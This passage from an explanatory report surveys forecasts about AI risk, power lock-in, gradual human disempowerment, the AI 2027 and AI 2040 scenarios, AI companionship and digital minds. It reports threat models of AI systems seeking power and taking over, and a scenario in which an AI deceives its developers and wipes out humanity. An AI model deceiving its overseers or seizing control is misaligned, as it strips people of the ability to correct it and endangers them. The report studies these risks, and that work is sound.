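| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
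| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. With the fourth premise included, the products are 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith, which is close for forecasts of this kind. The main disagreement is over the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times theirs. So they largely agree on how likely AI is to do trillions of dollars of damage, but disagree about whether people would then regain control.

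A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith accepted that such losses fall far short of the end of human control. He still gave a 40% chance that one would lead to the other, because a world that had already failed at the first four steps would be in bad shape. Someone would have released dangerous systems despite earlier warnings, and competition would be pushing others to do the same. But he also described how governments might respond to serious incidents with recalls, regulations and even global bans, much as some countries cut back nuclear power after accidents.

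The sixth premise, that a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe, is partly a question of values, so Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. The superforecasters' written arguments did little to change his mind on the other premises either, and he noted that their record on long-range questions is less proven. Still, the exercise left him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

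Carlsmith warned against putting much weight on his 5%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% is also a forecast for a particular year. If such systems already existed, the first premise would be certain and the other five would multiply to about 8%. Anyone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would therefore start from something like 8% if they accept his other numbers.

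Carlsmith raised his total estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future. Trying to write down the best available plan for controlling superintelligence had made him more pessimistic. He thought the plan was either to be lucky enough not to need much new science, or to have less capable AI systems do the science rapidly while people struggled to check their work.

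### Whether multiplying understates the risk

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought 5% was much too low and that the method was partly to blame. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he pointed out that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares thought Nate Silver had made this kind of mistake when he split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and multiplied their probabilities.

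The method goes wrong when forecasters don't raise the probabilities of later premises enough to account for the earlier ones being true. Suppose power-seeking is equally likely to be easy or hard to prevent. If it is easy, each of three bad steps has a 10% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 90% chance. Each step taken by itself has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%. Once the first step has happened, power-seeking is probably hard to prevent, so the second step should get 82%, and the third should get 89% if the first two have happened.

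Soares also thought that multiplying probabilities could make survival look unlikely. One could argue that humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for all six premises multiplied to 69%, and he took the lower result as a sign that he had made the same mistake himself.

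Carlsmith replied that some events do need many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, multiplying the probabilities is right. The skill is in splitting an argument where its parts are truly separate. He also objected that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for example if AI arrived within twenty years and the problem turned out to be easy.

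Carlsmith's three-premise version of his argument also gave about 5%, but this agreement is weak evidence because he had already worked through six premises and knew what total to expect. The superforecasters' answers fit Soares's concern slightly better. Their median probability for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Some of that difference could come from multiplying medians, as with LEAP's AGI forecast.

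Soares's main disagreement with Carlsmith was about warnings, and it would remain even if no probabilities were multiplied. He thought few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a useful warning was unlikely. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had with COVID-19. Carlsmith found the COVID-19 comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. He also said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise.

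### What AI safety specialists expect

People who work on these risks give much higher figures than the superforecasters do. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

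The question covered risks from any cause, and respondents understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (0.25 squared).

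Self-selection probably explains some of the high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers in general gave much lower ones in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, where 1,321 of them answered a similar question about AI alone, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. It also reports that people who came to a public discussion of the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event may tend to give high estimates, though the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later.

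Prominent individuals differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Public figures often don't say what period they mean, so their estimates can't be converted into yearly rates.

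In the comments under the February survey, one AI safety researcher estimated a chance of about 35% that AI systems will take over within ten years. That is a risk of about 4% a year, twenty times the rate that LEAP's median expert gives for a catastrophe in the rapid scenario, though AI systems could take control without killing a tenth of humanity. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the same researcher mostly accepts, expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive, on average, and gives a 25% chance that it would lead to human extinction within 300 years.

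## Who will hold power, and how long early decisions last

An AI takeover would by itself determine the course of the next fifty years. Some researchers think the next decade could do the same even if no AI system ever turns on people, because whoever controls the first systems that surpass human workers may be able to stay in control. That would require a country, company or small group to gain an unusual amount of power early on and to set up an arrangement that lasts. The second condition is easier to quantify.

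An arrangement can be a constitution, a treaty or one party's hold on a country. If it has the same chance h of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T, by the hazard-rate formula.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |

If an arrangement made now has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it will probably still exist in 2036 but not in 2076. If the chance is 0.1%, it will very likely exist in both years, and a correct forecast for 2036 would already include much of the forecast for 2076. Anyone who thinks the next decade will determine the next fifty years is in effect predicting that AI will push the yearly chance of collapse well below 1%.

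Few political arrangements have been that stable. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that START and New START, the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, until New START expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789. An arrangement with a 1% yearly chance of collapse would have about a 9% chance of lasting that long, but the Constitution is famous partly because it survived when many others didn't. Whether the original arrangement has lasted also depends on what counts as surviving, since Americans abolished slavery and gave women the vote under the same document.

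### How AI could make power permanent

No one has held power forever, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and institutions drift from what their founders intended. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how advanced AI could remove these limits. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

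Suppose a single dominant country, alliance or company wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue the goal of enforcing it. It puts the AGI in charge of an army and a police force of AI systems and robots, all built to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single attack can destroy it. The working copies might change as they learn, so it regularly reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares reloading the original to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means.

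MacAskill adds several other ways for power to last. Leaders might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies of themselves. A dictator who could choose the values of each new generation could make the population loyal and would have little need for secret police. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, even small powers could keep whatever they held at the start. Once there was little left to invent, new technology would stop disrupting the existing order.

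Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in when the range of its likely long-run outcomes narrows sharply. Society can keep changing in other ways. If either the US or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, that would probably count as lock-in, even if the winner's system of government changed many times afterwards.

A government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. If it is fairly sure of ten years in power, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government's risk of falling is 10% over the first ten years, 5% over the next twenty and 2.5% over the following forty, and keeps halving as the periods double. It then has about an 84% chance of lasting fifty years and about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If it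 faced the same 10% risk in every decade, its chance of lasting fifty years would be 59%, and its chance of lasting a thousand would be practically zero.

MacAskill argues that although civilisations have always changed, this one could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball always settles after an unpredictable spin. The analogy shows that change can end, but it gives no reason to expect the end before 2076, and for that he relies on the speed of AI progress. According to Forethought's summary of the essay, he estimates a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. Even so, he expects the variance in how good the long-run future could be to fall by only about a third this century.

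The plan also needs an AGI whose goal stays fixed for decades, and nobody can yet set an AI system's goal that reliably. But a failed attempt could end in an AI takeover, which might last just as long.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Lock-in of this kind needs a ruler who wants it. The position paper known as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose control without anyone planning it and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. AI could remove that need one task at a time.

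In the economy, AI would replace workers first and then the managers who decide what to produce. A firm that kept people in charge would be slower and more expensive than its competitors. As wages shrank, people would have less influence through what they buy.

AI systems would produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, an ideology that left its followers unable to feed themselves tended to die out with them. Once machines do the work, harmful ideas can spread without that check.

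States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers have had a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI to write and enforce its laws would have much less reason to do so. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an August 2025 interview that people who could no longer contribute economically could influence government only through activism. Democracies that let millions of unemployed people campaign full-time could fall behind governments that restricted civil liberties. He thinks this could happen even if every AI system does exactly what it is told.

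Each of these changes would make the others easier. Companies that grew rich from automation could pay for lobbying and for content that favours more automation, and the resulting laws would let them automate further.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The survival arithmetic applies to disempowerment too. If people had a 3% chance each year of regaining their influence, there would be a 22% chance that they still lacked it after fifty years.

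#### Who would still own the machines

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts much of the description but doubts the conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could make more copies of them, driving those wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, a small number of people would probably end up with nearly everything.

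He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the US, China and the leading AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. They are few enough to strike a deal, and each would have a strong reason to. He guesses that everyone losing power even though researchers had solved alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend) is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Because the process is slow, he thinks people could study it and respond as it happens.

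Defenders of the paper answer that ownership depends on the state. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing, and in an automated economy almost everyone would be like the pensioner. They also doubt that formal ownership brings real control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But this example also counts against them, because kings lost much of that power through a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of James II, which resembles a takeover more than a gradual loss of power.

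The defenders have a better reply on culture. Davidson expects people with money to reject content that harms them, but culture also shapes what people want, so their demand is not an independent check on it. He did find one version of the argument more convincing than he had expected, in which about twenty AI companies compete to sell systems with slightly wrong goals, and customers adopt beliefs that excuse the results because the systems are profitable.

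Davidson's outcome and the paper's would be nearly the same for most people, who would have no wage and no political influence whether power went to machines or to a hundred billionaires. Control by billionaires may not last as long, because they can quarrel, change their minds or die, unless AI lets them avoid all three.

#### Whether people would fight back

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, briefly answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax the wealth AI creates. This is a good answer as long as governments respond to voters. Kulveit and Duvenaud worry that governments might stop responding once they no longer need voters for anything besides their votes.

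The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a fuller case for resistance in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse and none that holds it back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they believe is happening. Depositors who think a bank will fail can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money, and people who think AI will make them powerless may organise long before it does. He expects movements and counter-movements, countries that go different ways, and sudden reversals. He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence.

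Jedlička is probably right that a smooth slide is unlikely. But his examples come from a past in which governments and employers depended on people. A general strike works because the economy stops without the strikers, and an army can refuse to fire on a crowd only if it consists of people. As AI takes over those jobs, opponents lose their strongest means of resistance. If so, resistance has its best chance while human work still matters, which makes political conflict more likely in the near term than later. Conflict wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in, because the winner of a struggle over AI could impose a lasting arrangement. Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the social processes he expects.

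### Democracies by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will rate as authoritarian. The index currently rates two, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the other eight, the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada, as democracies. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expect the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that it will reach four or more and a 5% chance that it will reach five or more.

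These figures fit a simple model quite well. If each of the eight had an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian by the end of 2040, the chance of at least two doing so would be 25% and the chance of at least three would be 6%. A 12% chance over that period is a little under 0.9% a year. At that rate, a given democracy would have about a 64% chance of surviving fifty years, and the chance that all eight would survive is about 3%. The model is crude because whatever topples one democracy may topple others, and the list of the ten largest economies will change. It also assumes a constant rate, although the panel forecast only to 2040.

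The panellists who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, and would make extreme political outcomes of all kinds more likely. The index may also miss part of the problem, because a country could keep holding fair elections for years while its government paid less and less attention to voters.

### Two scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

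The AI Futures Project has written one scenario in which early decisions become permanent and another in which governments try to prevent that. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI to speed up its research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and in January 2027 a new model can triple the pace. China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, steals that model in February. During 2027 OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.

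AI 2027 describes its story as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because AI's effect on its own development then drives events. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite evidence that its AI is deceiving it, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company rebuilds its systems so that people can monitor them. This works, but a small group of executives and officials ends up controlling superintelligence. Alexander describes the outcome in Astral Codex Ten as "oligarchy or extinction". In both endings, a few decisions made within months determine what happens for decades.

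The project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026 and covered that day in Axios' *First look* (2026), recommends that the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else act in their own interest. In the scenario, China agrees to a deal because it shares some of the fears about AI and is behind, so it would gain from enforced parity with the US.

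Alexander explains how the deal would work even if the two governments did not trust each other. Few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the governments could control all new supply. They would use sales records and the visible size of data centres to find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, then move them to licensed sites that each side could inspect. AI companies would publish their research, competitors in several countries would catch up, and the governments would together raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it, so neither would gain by using the truce to prepare for a race.

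In the story, both countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. These systems work on the alignment problem inside heavily guarded data centres. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are safe, governments give them the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human leaders in each country still decide ordinary policy. Plan A therefore ends in a deliberate lock-in. It resembles the AGI-enforced constitution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, but many countries would have had a decade to agree on it.

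Alexander argues against waiting longer because a treaty is more likely to collapse the longer it has to last. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, a deal would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty. China might also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed to develop dangerous AI in secret, which the project estimates would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller groups would eventually be able to do the same.

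#### Growth and work in the 2030s

Even with the slowdown, the changes are far larger than any survey median. The American economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and the governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output after the 2030s is about 200 times its starting size, an average of 70% growth a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even if progress is rapid.

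Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which Astral Codex Ten reports as $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Paying the 2035 amount to about 340 million Americans would take roughly $540 trillion a year, more than four times the world's current output. The dividend grows so fast because, in the story, it is tied to computing power.

Energy use is one reason to doubt these numbers. At today's efficiency, an economy 200 times as large would use about 4,000 terawatts, more than 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and well past the point where waste heat could become a problem. The dividend raises the problem that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because 92% of Americans would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. To keep that government honest, Plan A relies on open research, competing companies and trustworthy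 AI that advises voters.

#### Objections to Plan A

The most serious objection comes from Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which accepts that the United States and China could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, China would see it as an attempt to hold China back. Better inspection can't resolve this, because both countries could verify every chip and still disagree about who should be ahead.

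A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement couldn't find nationalisation among the many possibilities the scenario considers. The reader argued that if a president came to believe superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous, the simplest popular move would be to take over the AI companies, and that the US has legal powers and precedents for doing so. Nationalisation would change who holds power more than most of the plan's details would.

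Semafor reported that other critics, accelerationists who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", which is fair given the growth they describe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expected most people to argue about a summary a few sentences long, mainly the claims that AI development should slow down and that this requires a deal with China.

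The planners put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

### Proposals to slow down in 2026

Some AI developers asked for a slower pace in 2026, though for much less than Plan A. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net for people who lose their jobs.

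In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies not to wait for governments and to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify.

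Amodei called for a slowdown that month and gave details in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the leading companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. If five such generations separated today's models from superintelligence, waits of 90 days would add about 15 months, compared with ten years in Plan A. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

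The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

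## Relationships with AI systems and their moral standing

People could stay in control of AI systems and still come to depend on them for company. Some people already depend on them this way, so forecasts of AI companionship have data to start from. Forecasters know much less about whether an AI system could have experiences of its own. If it could, people might owe it something in return.

### AI companions

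In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's members what share of US adults would say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. A July 2025 AP-NORC poll had found that 6% did. The experts' median forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040, a rise of about one and a half percentage points a year. The public's median forecast for 2040 was 20%.

Experts' forecasts for 2040 varied widely. A quarter were below 16%, a quarter were above 40%, and a tenth were above 60%. Experts with high forecasts expected assistants in phones, cars and glasses to offer company in many short exchanges a day, even to people who had not sought it. One compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Experts with low forecasts thought most people would find such company unfulfilling, and some expected regulation after suicides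 that may have involved AI companions.

Polls of current use differ so widely that it is hard to tell whether the forecasts are on track. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 4% of US adults ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Seven months earlier, a larger share than that 4% had told AP-NORC that they used chatbots for companionship every day. In May, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reported that 35% had ever used an AI companion app and 8% used one frequently.

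Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of adult internet users as users of AI companions, but this includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for any of several personal purposes, including entertainment. A fifth of this group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when they felt lonely. That is close to Pew's figure, so the polls may differ mainly in how they define companionship.

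LEAP's forecast has the same ambiguity. Its rules for settling the question accept polls about emotional support or social interaction as well as companionship, so a broadly worded poll could produce a figure well above 15% for 2030 even if few people had changed their habits.

Some users become attached to chatbots. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. But 59% would rather talk to friends and family, and 11% would rather talk to AI.

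### Whether AI makes people lonelier

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, about two-thirds of experts and of the public, and half of superforecasters, expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Nobody will score these opinions for accuracy, and the evidence so far can't show whether they are right.

The largest recent study, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. They will be 65 to 72 in 2076. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, including 50% of those who used AI every day. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds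 of being very lonely.

A result like this could appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness, provided lonely people were more likely to turn to AI. Suppose a quarter of young people are very lonely, and 42% of the very lonely use AI for company, compared with 30% of the rest. Overall, 33% would use AI for company. About 32% of those users would be very lonely, compared with 22% of non-users, and their odds of being very lonely would be about 70% higher.

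AI could also make people lonelier, for example by taking up time they would otherwise spend with friends, or something else could affect both AI use and loneliness. Gallup's researchers said their data couldn't distinguish these explanations. Family income is one outside factor that can distort the results. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* (2026) reports a survey of 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 by the Rithm Project, a non-profit. Those from low-income households were much less likely to use AI but much more likely to be lonely, with 21% lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of those from high-income households. A study that ignored income would therefore miss part of any link between AI use and loneliness.

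Another weakness of the survey is that Gallup did not choose participants at random in 14 of the 16 countries. To find out whether AI companions cause loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one or go without, and follow both groups long enough for friendships to change.

The Rithm Project's interviews suggest that the effect may depend on why people use AI. Some people who used it for emotional support treated it as one source of help among several. Others used it instead of people because they felt they couldn't take their problems to anyone. One 24-year-old man said he had gone back to AI after noticing that people "got tired of me complaining about the same thing". Using AI may have spared him some embarrassment while also removing a reason to find friends who would listen.

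In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots hurt people who use them for support with loneliness. LEAP's panel, though, expects average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat until 2040, however fast AI progresses.

### When digital minds might exist

Users who believe that a chatbot cares about them are probably mistaken about today's systems, but the belief may be true of future ones. The survey behind *Futures with Digital Minds* counted both AI systems and simulated brains as digital minds, but only if they could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so an AI with faint feelings would not qualify.

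Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad ran the survey in February and March 2025. They recruited 67 participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The participants included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

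The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that they will ever exist. The table gives the median forecast for each date and the yearly rate it implies.

| Date | Chance that a digital mind exists by then | Yearly rate since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4.5% | |
| 2030 | 20% | 3.5% |
| 2040 | 40% | 2.8% |
| 2050 | 50% | 1.8% |
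| 2100 | 65% | 0.7% |

At these rates, the chance that someone will have created digital minds is about 33% by 2036 and 58% by 2076. The yearly rate falls partly because some participants thought researchers would either overcome the main obstacles soon or meet others that could take decades. Many also allowed for a catastrophe that would stop anyone from creating digital minds, so their forecasts would be higher if they assumed no catastrophe.

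The forecasts varied a lot by profession. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters. There were only seven professional forecasters, too few to prove much, but they are less likely than the digital minds researchers to have entered their field because they found the idea of digital minds plausible. The overall figure of 40% may therefore be too high.

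*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* is a useful check on the smaller survey because its sample of 582 AI researchers was less specialised. In May 2024, their median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. These figures are close to the smaller survey's, even though the paper used a looser definition, which should have produced higher ones.

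### How fast their numbers could grow

If the first digital mind appears in 2036, there may be very few that year, but by 2076 digital minds could outnumber people. A child takes about twenty years to raise, while a computer can copy a finished program very quickly. Training an AI system also takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained a digital mind would probably have enough chips to run thousands or millions of copies.

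Caviola and Saad asked how long after the creation of the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the *welfare capacity* (total capacity to be benefited or harmed) of a given number of humans. Participants assumed that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning and created by 2040. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Some participants expected far slower growth, so the average answer for a billion was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

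The median forecast amounts to a tenfold increase every year between the first year and the tenth. One argument for such fast growth was that the computing power used to train AI had been growing 4.6-fold a year while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a combined gain of nearly fourteenfold. But these figures describe training, and nobody knows how long such growth can last.

Energy is a more serious obstacle to reaching a trillion digital minds. If each used as much energy as a human brain, as one participant suggested, it would need about 20 watts. A billion would then need 20 gigawatts, about 0.1% of the world's current energy use, and a trillion would need 20 terawatts, about as much as the whole world uses now.

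For digital minds to match a billion humans by 2036, the first would have to exist by about 2031, which has about a 22% chance on the survey's figures. To match a billion by 2076, the first would have to exist by about 2071, which has about a 57% chance. Even 22% is high for such a large change, but it probably reflects the participants' enthusiasm for the subject. The forecast for 2076 depends much less on exactly when the first one appears, because many more would have time to follow.

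Most digital minds might have little contact with people. The median participant expected 10% of them to be designed for social interaction, though about a third of participants expected most of them to be.

### Whether a computer can have experiences

These forecasts depend heavily on the survey's 90% estimate that digital minds are possible at all. A sceptic who put that chance at 20% but agreed with the survey about everything else would put the chance of a digital mind by 2100 at about 14% (0.65 ÷ 0.9 × 0.2) instead of 65%.

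People who think digital minds are possible usually argue that the brain produces experience because of what its parts do, not what they are made of. In one thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on talking and behaving as before. If experience needs living cells, it must disappear at some point, either suddenly with one particular cell or gradually while the person insists that nothing has changed. Supporters of this argument find both possibilities hard to believe.

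Sceptics reply that experience may depend on living tissue in ways nobody understands yet, so a chip that copied a cell's signals might not copy everything that matters. The American philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. On this view, a simulated brain would not feel pain either. The usual answer is that simulating some things does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. No experiment has settled whether experience is more like rain or more like addition.

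Sceptics also draw an argument from AI progress. Today's systems can write, program and hold conversations, yet most researchers doubt that they feel anything. If those researchers are right, intelligence can develop without experience, and companies could build AI that does nearly everything people do without creating a digital mind. Supporters suspect that people keep raising the standard for consciousness. Some participants thought that many people would have judged today's systems conscious if they had appeared suddenly a decade ago.

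Some critics object to research on AI welfare for practical reasons. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has called it "premature, and frankly dangerous". Others worry that concern for machines would come at the expense of people, or would let companies blame an AI system for harm their own staff had caused. These objections explain why someone who thinks digital minds are unlikely might oppose preparing for them, though they don't show that such minds are impossible.

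### Claims to rights and public belief

Asking an AI system whether it has experiences wouldn't settle the question. It learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could claim to have them when it doesn't, and companies often train their systems to deny having any. The median forecasts of Caviola and Saad's participants were that, ten years after the first digital mind, 14% of AI systems built for conversation would consistently and falsely claim to have experiences, and 11.5% of digital minds would consistently deny theirs.

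They still expected many digital minds to claim experiences and rights of their own. The median estimate was an 88% chance that at least 10,000 would consistently claim to have good or bad experiences by then. It was 80% for claims to legal protection from harm and 70% for claims to civil rights, such as owning themselves or voting. But 10,000 is a low threshold, since it would be only one in every 100,000 if there were a billion digital minds, and a single company selling AI friends might be enough to reach it.

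Participants' median forecasts for the same date were that, in countries with digital minds, 60% of citizens would believe that such minds exist, 50% would support giving them basic protection from harm and 30% would support giving them civil rights. They also gave a 37.5% chance that the rights of digital minds would be among the five most contentious issues in American politics.

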